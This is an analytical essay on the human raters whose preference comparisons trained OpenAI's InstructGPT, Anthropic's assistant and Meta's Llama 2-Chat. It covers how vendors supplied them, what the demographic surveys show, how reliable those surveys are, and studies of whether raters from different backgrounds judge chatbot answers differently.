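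The researchers also gave no figures and did not explain what caused the difference. One vendor's raters may have been careless or poor writers, or the vendor may have explained Meta's guidelines badly. Its raters may instead have had different ideas about what makes a good answer. Better training can fix carelessness but not a difference in values. If Meta had named the vendors, outsiders could at least have looked into where each one recruited its workers and how it managed them.

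Meta probably did not run a controlled experiment on this. In an interview for Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), Scialom said that experiments on such a large project were too expensive for the team to test every factor, and that Meta often had to make decisions without knowing whether they were right. So the remark about vendors is best read as an observation by people who had seen a lot of data, not as a measured result.

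It is also weaker evidence about comparisons than about written examples. Touvron and colleagues argued that people probably differ less when they choose between two answers than when they write their own, because someone who can't write a good poem may still recognise one. If so, changing vendors would have affected the comparisons less. But this argument only covers differences in skill. Two people equally good at recognising a well-written letter of advice may still disagree about whether the advice is right, so comparisons from equally skilled raters at different vendors could still have led to different reward models.

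### Comparisons from other developers

Meta's own raters made slightly less than half of the comparisons Meta listed for training its reward models. The rest came from public datasets, including data from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Share of those listed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness and safety | 1,418,091 | 48.5% |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | 35.6% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 6.0% |
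| Anthropic, helpful | 122,387 | 4.2% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 43,966 | 1.5% |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.1% |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 0.5% |

Anthropic's two datasets contain 166,353 comparisons, or 5.7% of the 2,920,903 in the table. (The total printed in Meta's paper is slightly lower, but the percentage is the same.) OpenAI's two datasets make up 6.5%. They come from earlier projects on summarising text and answering questions using web searches, not from InstructGPT, whose comparisons OpenAI never released.

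Meta first used the public data to train its reward models while it waited for its own raters' work. It later kept the public data because it saw no harm in it. Touvron and colleagues also thought the extra variety might make the chatbot less likely to learn to give answers that the reward model overrated.

The 5.7% figure does not measure how much Anthropic's raters influenced Llama 2-Chat, because Meta mixed the data differently for its two reward models. For the helpfulness model, Meta used all its own helpfulness comparisons and added a sample of its safety comparisons and the public data. Meta's description of the proportions is ambiguous. If its helpfulness comparisons made up half the training set, Anthropic's share would have been about 5% if Meta drew the other half evenly from everything else, or about 3% if Meta split that half equally between its own safety data and the public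 datasets.

Anthropic's raters had a much larger share in the safety model. Meta trained it on all its own safety comparisons and all 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which together made up 90% of the mixture. Helpfulness data made up the other 10%. In one experiment, Touvron and colleagues put Meta's full set of safety data at about 100,000 samples. If Meta had about 100,000 safety comparisons, then Anthropic's share of the training set was

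0.9 × 43,966 / (43,966 + 100,000) = 27%

Meta would have needed about 650,000 safety comparisons, nearly half of its collection, to bring Anthropic's share down to 5.7%. This estimate is rough because the samples in that experiment may not correspond exactly to comparisons.

During PPO, Meta used the safety model's score for prompts it had tagged as risky and for any response that the safety model scored below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Anthropic had mostly let its raters decide for themselves what counted as harmful, so Llama 2-Chat's safety training drew on their personal judgements as well as the judgements of Meta's raters, who had much more detailed guidelines.

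This makes comparisons between the two companies' chatbots harder to interpret. If Llama 2-Chat and Anthropic's assistant both refuse a request, they may have learned the refusal partly from the same few hundred Americans, so the shared refusal doesn't show that two separate groups of raters objected to similar requests.

### Who supplied Meta's raters

There is good evidence that Scale AI supplied data for a later model, Llama 3.1. In its announcement about that model, the company said it had provided a large amount of data for both fine-tuning and RLHF. Scale AI called itself a launch partner when Llama 2 came out, but it offered to help businesses adapt the finished model and did not claim to have supplied Llama 2's raters.

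Statements from other companies don't settle who the raters were either. In a press release on the day of the launch, *Defined.ai Partners with Meta to Launch Llama 2* (2023), the AI data marketplace Defined.ai called itself Meta's partner and said it had signed a statement supporting Meta's open approach. Surge AI, another vendor, listed Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers for human feedback in its profile on the recruitment site Wellfound, but did not mention any particular model.

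The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* that he had heard rumours of Scale working with every major lab, including Meta. This is weak evidence about Llama 2, though it fits Scale's later statement. Lambert also estimated from the prices in known contracts that Meta's reported comparisons cost $6 million to $10 million, or about $4 to $7 each. Scialom recalled an annotation budget in the millions of dollars, which is consistent with this. But these are estimates of what Meta paid its vendors, and raters might have received only a small part of that money.

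Who the raters were could depend heavily on the vendor. Surge described its workforce as based in the United States. Scale had a subsidiary, Remotasks, which recruited workers in countries such as Kenya. According to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, which drew on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, some of the Kenyan workers did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale, or what their labels were for. If Meta's raters worked under similar conditions, some may not know they helped to train Llama 2.

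Llama 2's raters also indirectly influenced Llama 3. Scialom told Latent Space that the team had Llama 2 write the example answers used to begin Llama 3's chatbot training, because human answers would have been worse. Llama 3 therefore first imitated a chatbot those raters had shaped, before any new raters had compared its responses.

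## What the demographic surveys show

OpenAI and Anthropic each asked their raters to fill in a short, anonymous questionnaire about themselves and published the totals. At OpenAI, 19 of the roughly 40 people who worked on InstructGPT answered. At Anthropic, 115 general workers and 28 of the roughly 30 select workers answered.

The Anthropic head counts in this table come from Bai and colleagues. Ouyang and colleagues published only percentages for OpenAI, so the OpenAI counts were reconstructed from those. A dash means the company's published table has no such category.

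| | OpenAI (19) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender** | | | |
| Men | 9 (50%) | 54 (47%) | 15 (54%) |
| Women | 8 (44%) | 60 (52%) | 13 (46%) |
| Nonbinary (OpenAI: or other) | 1 (6%) | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| **Age** | | | |
| 18–24 | 5 (26%) | 0 | 2 (7%) |
| 25–34 | 9 (47%) | 29 (25%) | 11 (39%) |
| 35–44 | 2 (11%) | 39 (34%) | 12 (43%) |
| 45–54 | 2 (11%) | 27 (23%) | 3 (11%) |
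| 55 and over | 1 (5%) | 18 (16%) | 0 |
| **Education** | | | |
| No degree | 2 (11%) | 40 (35%) | 5 (18%) |
| College degree | 10 (53%) | 62 (54%) | 16 (57%) |
| Graduate degree | 7 (37%) | 12 (10%) | 4 (14%) |
| **Ethnicity** | | | |
| White | 6 (32%) | 94 (82%) | 19 (68%) |
| Southeast Asian | 10 (53%) | – | – |
| East Asian | 1 (5%) | – | – |
| Asian | – | 3 (3%) | 3 (11%) |
| Black | 2 (11%) | 10 (9%) | 1 (4%) |
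| Hispanic or Latino | 3 (16%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (4%) |
| Middle Eastern (Anthropic: or North African) | 0 | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Native American or Alaska Native (OpenAI: or Indigenous) | 0 | 2 (2%) | 0 |
| Pacific Islander | – | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Other | – | 2 (2%) | 4 (14%) |

OpenAI's ethnicity answers add up to 22 because respondents could choose more than one. A few of Anthropic's respondents declined to give their age, ethnicity or education, or put their education under "other", and the table leaves them out.

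### What the companies asked

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked about gender, age, ethnicity and education. OpenAI also asked about nationality, and Anthropic about sexual orientation and disability. Of Anthropic's 115 general workers, 19 were gay, lesbian or bisexual, which is probably above the national share. 106 of the 115 reported no disability.

Neither company published anything about its raters' politics, religion, income or first language. These details would have been at least as useful as some of those the companies did ask for. For example, a rater's religion probably affects the choice between a religious and a secular reply more than the rater's age does.

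Education is a poor guide to income, at least on MTurk. Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* found that US MTurk workers were more likely than other working adults to have a degree, but 74% of them lived in households earning $75,000 a year or less, compared with 47% of working adults. Anthropic's raters may therefore not have been well-off professionals, even if the education levels in its table suggest that they were.

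### Turning OpenAI's percentages back into people

OpenAI's survey had 19 respondents, so most of its percentages fit only one head count. Exactly half of the people who gave their gender were men, which is impossible with 19 answers, so one person must have skipped the question. The other 18 were nine men, eight women and one person who was nonbinary or other.

The nationality figures also fit 18 answers. Four people out of 18 are 22% and three are 17%, which matches OpenAI's table, whereas out of 19 they would be 21% and 16%. The respondents were therefore four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. OpenAI printed 5% for each of the last seven countries, although one person in 18 is 5.6%, which rounds to 6%. This is probably a rounding error. No other split of 18 or 19 people fits the table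 as closely.

The percentages are imprecise because only 19 people answered, so each person accounts for five or six percentage points. If the one person who gave no nationality was American, the American share among respondents was 21% instead of 17%. Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that 75% of their raters were under 35, but the count was 14 of the 19 who answered, or 74%.

### Who the "Southeast Asian" raters were

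Ouyang and colleagues described their raters as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. By nationality, only seven of the 18 were, three of them American and four Filipino. The description holds only if the four Bangladeshis are included, for a total of 11, but Bangladesh is in South Asia.

The ethnicity question probably explains the mix-up. Ten people described themselves as Southeast Asian, but the Philippines is the only Southeast Asian country among the nationalities listed. OpenAI's table has no South Asian category, so the four Bangladeshis and the Indian probably chose the nearest label available. Together with the four Filipinos, they make nine. The tenth could be the person who gave no nationality, or an American or Canadian with family from the region. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not publish each person's answers to the two questions together. Otherwise, the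 five South Asians chose a label that fitted them even less well or left the question blank.

The ethnicity label matters to anyone trying to guess what these raters valued. The Philippines is mostly Catholic and Bangladesh is mostly Muslim, and the two countries differ in language, politics and history. A reader who saw only the ethnicity figures would think half the respondents shared a regional background, when only about a fifth were Filipino. Nationality doesn't determine an individual's religion either, so the survey would have been more informative if OpenAI had asked about religion.

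Elsewhere in their paper, Ouyang and colleagues described their raters as mostly living in the United States or Southeast Asia, but the published survey has a question about nationality and none about where people lived. A Bangladeshi respondent might have been working from Dhaka or from New York.

Even with these uncertainties, the OpenAI respondents were varied in nationality for such a small group, with ten nationalities among the 18 people who answered that question. They varied much less in age and education. Most were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a degree.

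### Anthropic's raters and the US population

Anthropic recruited its MTurk workers in the United States, so it makes sense to compare them with the US population. Ganguli and colleagues did this for the red-team project and reported that 79% of participants were white, against a Census Bureau estimate of 75.8%. They described white people as slightly over-represented.

This probably understates the gap. Anthropic's survey listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" as an alternative to "White or Caucasian", and the ethnicity counts add up to 115, so each person appears only once. The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin in a separate question, and its 75.8% includes Hispanic people who identify as white. Without them, the white share of the population was about 59%. Anthropic's general workers were 82% white, more than 20 points above that figure.

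Only one of the 115 general workers chose the Hispanic category. Hispanic people made up about 19% of the US population, so a representative group would have had about 22. Some Hispanic respondents may have chosen "white" because the survey counted each person in only one category, but it is unlikely that 20 did. Black respondents were 9% of the group, compared with about 14% of the population, and Asian respondents were 3%, compared with about 6%.

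Ganguli and colleagues reported that 66% of their participants had at least a college degree, twice the census figure of 32.9%.

Much of this probably reflects who works on MTurk rather than any choice by Anthropic. Pew Research Center found that 77% of US workers on MTurk were white, compared with 65% of working adults, and that 51% had a degree, compared with 36%. These figures are a rough guide, because Pew surveyed volunteers several years before Anthropic's project. Anthropic's general workers were somewhat whiter and better educated than even the MTurk workers in Pew's survey.

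Anthropic's general workers were also older than the MTurk workers in Pew's survey. Pew found that 88% of MTurk workers were under 50, whereas 39% of Anthropic's general workers were 45 or over and none was under 25. Anthropic required "Master" status to ensure careful work, which may explain the difference. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed US workers and found that more than half thought the requirement unreasonable, because Amazon had reportedly stopped granting the status. One worker said that nobody had received it since 2019. If so, a 24-year-old in early 2022 would have had to earn it by about the age of 21, so the requirement may have excluded nearly all the youngest workers.

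The select workers were younger and less white than the general workers. Nine of the 28 select workers did not choose "white", although four of them chose only "other". About half of the select group came from Upwork, which may account for some of the difference, but Anthropic did not break the answers down by platform. Since general workers mainly did red-team tasks, the share of them who chose "white" (82%) poorly describes the people behind the helpfulness data.

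### One survey in two papers

Ganguli and colleagues published a demographic table with answers from 115 of the 324 people in the red-team project. The answers almost certainly come from the same survey that Bai and colleagues reported, because every count for gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity and education matches the general-worker column in their paper. The only addition is two people with an "other" disability, whom the earlier table left out. The two papers therefore provide one piece of evidence about Anthropic's raters, not two.

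The figures in the text of the red-teaming paper do not match its table. According to the table, 81.7% of respondents were white and 64.3% had a degree, while the text gives 79% and 66%. The text figures fit if one adds the 28 select workers:

- white: (94 + 19) / (115 + 28) = 113/143 = 79%
- college degree or higher: (74 + 20) / (115 + 28) = 94/143 = 66%

Ganguli and colleagues probably calculated the percentages in the text from all 143 respondents but included only the general workers in the table. Anthropic has published two slightly different sets of figures for its raters, though the difference is too small to change any conclusion.

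It also makes the response rate uncertain. The rate was 44% if the 324 participants included all 28 select workers who answered, and 35% if the table covers every participant who answered. The red-team project continued until June 2022, but Bai and colleagues published these counts in April, so anyone who joined after that could not have answered.

### How much the missing answers could matter

People who answer a voluntary survey may differ from those who ignore it. Worst-case bounds show how much this could matter by giving the lowest and highest share that a group could have had in the whole pool. Suppose the pool has N people, n of them answered, and k of those belong to the group. The group's share is k/N if none of the people who didn't answer belong to it, and (k + N − n)/N if all of them do.

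Three of the 18 OpenAI raters who answered the survey were American, on a team of about 40. The American share of the whole team could therefore be anywhere from 7.5% (3/40), if none of the 22 who didn't answer were American, to 62.5% (25/40), if all of them were. This assumes that the team had exactly 40 members, that everyone who answered belonged to it, and that they told the truth. Using 39, the number of raters OpenAI thanked, would change these bounds by at most about a percentage point.

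| Group | Number among those who answered | Assumed pool | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, American | 3 of 18 | 40 | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| OpenAI, women | 8 of 18 | 40 | 20% | 75% |
| OpenAI, under 35 | 14 of 19 | 40 | 35% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI, with a degree | 17 of 19 | 40 | 42.5% | 95% |
| Anthropic select workers, white | 19 of 28 | 30 | 63% | 70% |
| Anthropic select workers, women | 13 of 28 | 30 | 43% | 50% |
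| Anthropic red-team project, white | 94 of 114 | 324 | 29% | 94% |

(One of the 115 respondents in the red-team project declined to give an ethnicity.)

The distance between the two bounds equals the share of the pool that did not answer. It is 55 points for nationality at OpenAI and 7 points for Anthropic's select workers. The survey of select workers is therefore close to a full count, even though it has only 28 answers, and white raters were clearly a majority of that group. If "around 30" meant 32, the range would be 59% to 72%, still a majority. The survey of general workers has four times as many answers, but its bounds are much further apart.

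The bounds are deliberately extreme. Only three of the 18 people who gave a nationality were American. For Americans to have been a majority of OpenAI's team, at least 18 of the 22 who gave none would have had to be American, which is possible but unlikely. If the 18 who answered were a random sample of the team, the 95% range for the number of Americans would be 3 to 14, or at most 35% of the team. They weren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger, but most of OpenAI's raters were probably not American.

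A similar check suggests that white people were over-represented in Anthropic's red-team project. Of the participants who gave their ethnicity, 82% were white. For the white share of all 324 participants to match the national 59%, only about 46% of the rest could have been white, so the people who answered would have to be very different from those who did not.

### Whether the raters told the truth

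Huang and colleagues analysed the answers of about 150 US MTurk workers, and 80% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt it violated their privacy. The share who said they would do so was 52% for questions about age, 41.5% for gender and 32.2% for education.

These numbers are alarming, but they don't mean that half of the ages in Anthropic's table are false. Huang and colleagues asked which kinds of question led workers to lie, not how often they lied. They also accepted the first 207 people who took the survey and then discarded 59 responses as spam or incomplete, so their sample may not represent MTurk workers well. It is even less clear how far the findings apply to Anthropic's raters, who had long records of approved work, or to OpenAI's contractors, whom it hired through other channels.

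Anthropic followed some of Huang and colleagues' recommendations by collecting no names with the answers and letting people decline any question. Hardly anyone declined; among the general workers, two people withheld their age, one their ethnicity and nobody their gender. Either most respondents were comfortable with the questions, or those who were not skipped the survey.

Workers may still have doubted that the survey was anonymous. MTurk attaches an identifying number to every response, and Huang and colleagues point out that a simple search for this number can reveal a worker's name, photographs and Amazon reviews. Bai and colleagues did not say whether they ran their survey through MTurk.

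False answers would have little effect on the reported gender balance, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women among Anthropic's general workers had each claimed to be the other gender, the 54 men and 60 women in the table would really have been 52 men and 62 women. Errors would distort the counts of small groups more. If two people selected "Asian" by mistake, a group with one Asian respondent would appear to have three.

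The main findings on ethnicity are harder to explain this way. For the group to match the population, around 20 Hispanic workers would have had to conceal their background. Huang and colleagues' percentages cover age, gender and education, and give no particular reason to expect that much concealment about ethnicity.

### Counting people instead of labels

A survey counts every rater once, but some raters made many more comparisons than others. In Bai and colleagues' select group, the MTurk workers were about half of the people but made 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week.

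The effect on the ethnic balance could be large. Suppose that 15 of the 30 select workers came from each platform, that people on the same platform did equal amounts of work, and that everyone in the group was white except the nine respondents who did not choose "white". If all nine came from Upwork, which supplied 15 to 20% of the comparisons, they made 9/15 of its share, or 9 to 12% of the total. If all nine came from MTurk, they made 48 to 51% of the total.

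The imbalance was greater in the red-team project, where about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. All of them could in principle be among those who did not answer the survey. Ganguli and colleagues noted that they could not study how demographics affected the attacks because they had collected the survey answers anonymously. Anonymity probably made the answers more honest.

It is unclear which way this would have shifted the results. Pew Research Center found that 35% of MTurk workers without a degree got most or all of their income from the site, compared with 15% of graduates, and that those without degrees used it more often. If Anthropic's workers followed this pattern, graduates would have made a smaller share of the comparisons than their share of the workforce. But Anthropic chose its select workers from MTurk partly for their output, and 20 of the 28 select workers who answered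 the survey had degrees, a higher proportion than among the general workers.

OpenAI's raters may have shared the work more evenly, since Ouyang and colleagues described them as working full-time. This is a guess, because the researchers published no figures on how much each rater did.

### An earlier OpenAI survey

OpenAI had asked most of the same questions in 2020, when it trained a model to write summaries, and 21 raters answered. The nationality figures are consistent with 20 answers: nine Americans, six Filipinos, and one person each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Nine of the 21 raters were white and 13 were women.

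Three of the 18 InstructGPT respondents were American. The share was much higher among the earlier respondents, who worked on summaries, and none of them were Bangladeshi. OpenAI used Upwork and Scale AI for both projects, and also used Lionbridge for the summaries. Some of the difference may be chance because the numbers are so small, but the people changed from one project to the next, which is a reason not to treat one survey as describing OpenAI's raters in general.

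The 2020 survey also supports the explanation for the ten "Southeast Asian" respondents at InstructGPT. Its ethnicity table had no South Asian category either, but it had a row for people whose ethnic identity was not listed, and two people chose it. The InstructGPT table has no such row, so a Bangladeshi rater may not have found a better description than "Southeast Asian".

Meta later used comparisons from the summarisation project and from Anthropic to help train its reward models for Llama 2. Other companies' surveys therefore provide some demographic information about the raters for about 12% of the comparisons Meta listed, but there is none about Meta's own raters, who made 1.4 million comparisons.

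## Would different raters have chosen differently?

The raters' backgrounds matter only if other people would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in two ways for InstructGPT. Both results were reassuring, but neither test used people who differed much from the original raters.

### OpenAI's held-out raters

For the first test, OpenAI hired a second group of raters through the same vendors. These raters took no screening test and produced no training data. OpenAI measured how often they preferred each model's answers to those of a reference model trained only to imitate the example answers. By this measure, the new raters favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3 about as strongly as the original raters did. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT had not simply overfitted to its original raters' preferences.

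That conclusion is sound but limited, because GPT-3 was easy to beat. Someone who asks for a story about a frog and gets a list of writing assignments will be disappointed whatever their religion or politics. In a harder test, both groups would have chosen between InstructGPT answers that took different sides on a moral question.

The second group also came from the same labour market as the first. Its members were presumably also fluent in English, comfortable with online piecework and willing to do it for what OpenAI paid. The result is therefore evidence about other people whom Upwork and Scale AI might have supplied, and much weaker evidence about the public. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wrote that broader groups of users, and prompts on which people disagree, needed more study.

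Ouyang and colleagues also reported that two original raters preferred the same answer 72.6% of the time and two held-out raters 77.3%, with margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points. This is odd, because OpenAI had screened the original raters for agreement with its researchers, which should have made them more alike. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the held-out raters may have had easier pairs to judge. Ouyang and colleagues did not say whether the two groups were given the same pairs.

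### Predicting the choices of a missing group

For the second test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and checked how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this leaving out each group in turn, using three random seeds. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had been trained on.

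The difference is 2.8 percentage points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when predicting the choices of new raters. The loss is modest, but it mostly reflects the habits of individuals rather than their backgrounds. Ouyang and colleagues did not say how they formed the groups. If they did it at random, each group of about eight people probably had a similar mix of nationalities, and a model would have been trained on the choices of several Filipinos before being tested on those in the fifth group. Leaving out all the Americans, for example, would have better tested whether background matters, though the result would have been noisy with so few people.

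An average over all prompts can also hide a large disagreement about a few of them. Suppose the missing group had the opposite preference to everyone else on every prompt that asked for a moral judgement (1.1% of the total), so that the model's accuracy on these prompts fell from 72.4% to 27.6%. Its overall accuracy would fall by only

0.011 × (72.4 − 27.6) = 0.5 percentage points

which is less than the 0.9-point margin of error on the result. The test could not have detected even a complete split over moral questions.

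Some disagreement may also have gone unseen because most of OpenAI's comparisons were between answers from models that had learned to imitate the same examples. To bring out differing preferences in their own dataset, Zhang and colleagues deliberately generated answers that differed from one another, and had at least ten people judge the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

### Anthropic's and Meta's figures

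Neither Anthropic nor Meta reported a test with held-out raters like OpenAI's, but both published related figures. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers and raters on about 320 pairs of responses and found average agreement of about 63%. With so few pairs, the sampling error alone is around five points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the pairs were a poor sample, because their preference model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

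The largest preference model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' choices did, even though the model was trained on the raters' choices. This is most likely because individual raters make mistakes, which partly cancel out when a model is trained on thousands of choices. If so, some of the disagreement between researchers and raters came from inconsistency rather than different standards.

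In another experiment, Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. It then trained a chatbot to score highly on the first model and checked its scores on the second. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave increasingly higher scores than the second. Anthropic split the data rather than the people, so the experiment didn't test different raters. But it shows that preference models can diverge even when largely the same people made the comparisons for both. A study that trained one model on women's choices and another on men's would therefore need to compare their divergence with that of two models trained on a random split.

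Meta tested its two reward models on choices from several datasets:

| Whose choices | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 80.0% | 65.2% |

Meta's helpfulness model predicted the choices of Anthropic's raters better than those of Meta's own, but this doesn't mean it had acquired the tastes of Anthropic's raters. Meta had trained its models on choices from both groups, so neither set tests them on unfamiliar raters. Meta's pairs were also harder to tell apart. The helpfulness model predicted the choices of Meta's raters 80.7% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had marked it as negligibly better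 or were unsure.

Meta also tried a reward model from Open Assistant, a separate project. It predicted 67.7% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% in Meta's. Meta's raters might have had unusual preferences, but the similarity of the responses they compared could explain the low figure just as well.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The gap between OpenAI's 73% and Anthropic's 63% doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had more consistent raters, because differences in the material can easily produce a gap of that size. Anthropic's preference model picked the intended answer in 86% of the pairs in a test the company designed to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On the 320 ordinary pairs, its choices matched the researchers' only slightly more than 63% of the time.

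The rates also depend on how often people would agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. With two answers to choose from, p_e is 0.5, so for OpenAI's original raters

κ = (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

Suppose two people label single responses as safe or unsafe, and each calls 90% of them safe. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. An agreement rate of 90% on this task is therefore no better, relative to chance, than 73% on OpenAI's.

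Meta used a different correction, Gwet's AC, for the agreement scores in its evaluations because it was the most stable across different kinds of measurement. In the simplest version, chance agreement in the safety example is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which gives a score of 0.88 instead of 0.44. Meta's raters used scales with more than two points, so its calculation was more complicated, but the choice of statistic is probably part of the reason its safety scores were as high as 0.95.

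Correcting for chance agreement cannot account for one task being harder than another. To find out whether background affects choices, researchers need to show the same responses to people with different backgrounds.

### The same conversations, different people

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Google researchers using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across ethnic and age groups. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A reply counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

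In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, reported that 70% of the Black raters called this reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. The history of racist violence in the United States is a plausible reason for the gap. But Homan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so the gap is not typical. With about two dozen people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large in a handful of the 350 conversations.

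For their main analysis, Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from raters in the United States and India, for a total of 252 people and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model separated the effect of the rater from that of the conversation. Ethnicity mattered most in combination with gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters reacted especially strongly to how harmful a conversation was, but only ten raters were Indigenous, so the evidence for that group is weak.

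The analysis may understate how much people differ. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable, using unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They checked suspicious cases by hand, but as in OpenAI's screening test, a sincere dissenter can look like a careless worker.

Researchers can also measure the effect of background by comparing how much people agree within their own group and with outsiders. *GRASP* (2023) applied this method to the 350 conversations and found that neither age nor gender by itself was associated with judgements of safety. White men agreed most among themselves, and Asian women least. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) used the method on content that was not purely text. Black raters had an agreement score of 0.257 with each other and 0.230 with everyone else,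 where 1 would be perfect agreement. They were the only broad group whose difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested. Men agreed very slightly more with outsiders than with other men.

These scores are low even within groups. Two Black raters picked at random would often have disagreed, so a company that hired one Black rater to represent Black users would have learned mostly that person's views.

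Professional role made a large difference in the Google experiment. Aroyo and colleagues compared the raters' majority verdict with that of in-house safety experts, who write guidelines for such work. They differed in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert called the reply unsafe and the majority called it safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A company that selects raters for agreement with its own specialists could therefore end up with much stricter raters than a random group of the public.

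Raters in the same profession can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. One scored responses higher than a second in 52% of cases and lower in only 15%. The first expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how well the AI kept appropriate boundaries, and the second gave 163 of them a 2. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which matches neither expert's judgement. Three people are too few to say much about experts in general, but carelessness seems unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

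### When people write their own prompts

If older people rank a chatbot lower than younger people do, they may dislike answers that younger people enjoy, or they may ask about subjects the chatbot handles badly. The distinction matters most for Anthropic and Meta, whose raters wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers, so a different group might have changed both the prompts and the judgments.

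Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues studied both effects in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what made an answer good.

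Background had some influence on what people asked about. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, religion and region of birth were related to which of 22 topics people discussed. They found a significant relationship in 11% of the tests, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women talked more than men about gender and LGBTQ+ issues. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. But the type of conversation the researchers requested affected 21 of the 22 topics, so a company's instructions to its raters could easily matter more than whom it hires.

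The models' rankings also varied by region. Among the 21 models, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher with participants in Africa than it did overall, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model ranked seven places lower with those in Asia. How much of this was due to taste is unclear. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation, but participants still chose their own topics. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily, so a model's rank in a small regional group can shift several places by chance.

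Some participants asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still differed in their preferences, so the choice of topic can't explain all of the differences. But 14 people are too few to safely attribute the differences to religion.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew panels from their US sample, gave each panel its highest-rated model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated that model. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely to choose a poor model than panels of 100. All-male panels did worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels did slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white.

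OpenAI's 40 raters and Anthropic's 30 select workers fall within the range of panel sizes in the simulation. The comparison is loose, because a panel choosing among 21 finished models makes one decision, while a reward model learns from many thousands of decisions. PRISM covers 75 countries, but its participants all spoke English. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) also point out in *PLURAL* that more than 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain.

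A much larger experiment found that age was the most important trait. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each discuss a subject of their choice with two anonymous models side by side, sending both the same messages. The study ranked 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 within a political group and 1.3 within an ethnic group. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in those age groups, respectively.

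Age is also one of the traits on which the early rater pools differed most. OpenAI's survey respondents were much younger than Anthropic's general workers. If generations judge answers differently, this might have made the two companies' reward models differ. But Petrova and colleagues let people choose their own topics, so some of the age effect may come from the questions. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, and a model can move several places among others with similar scores without much change in how people feel about it.

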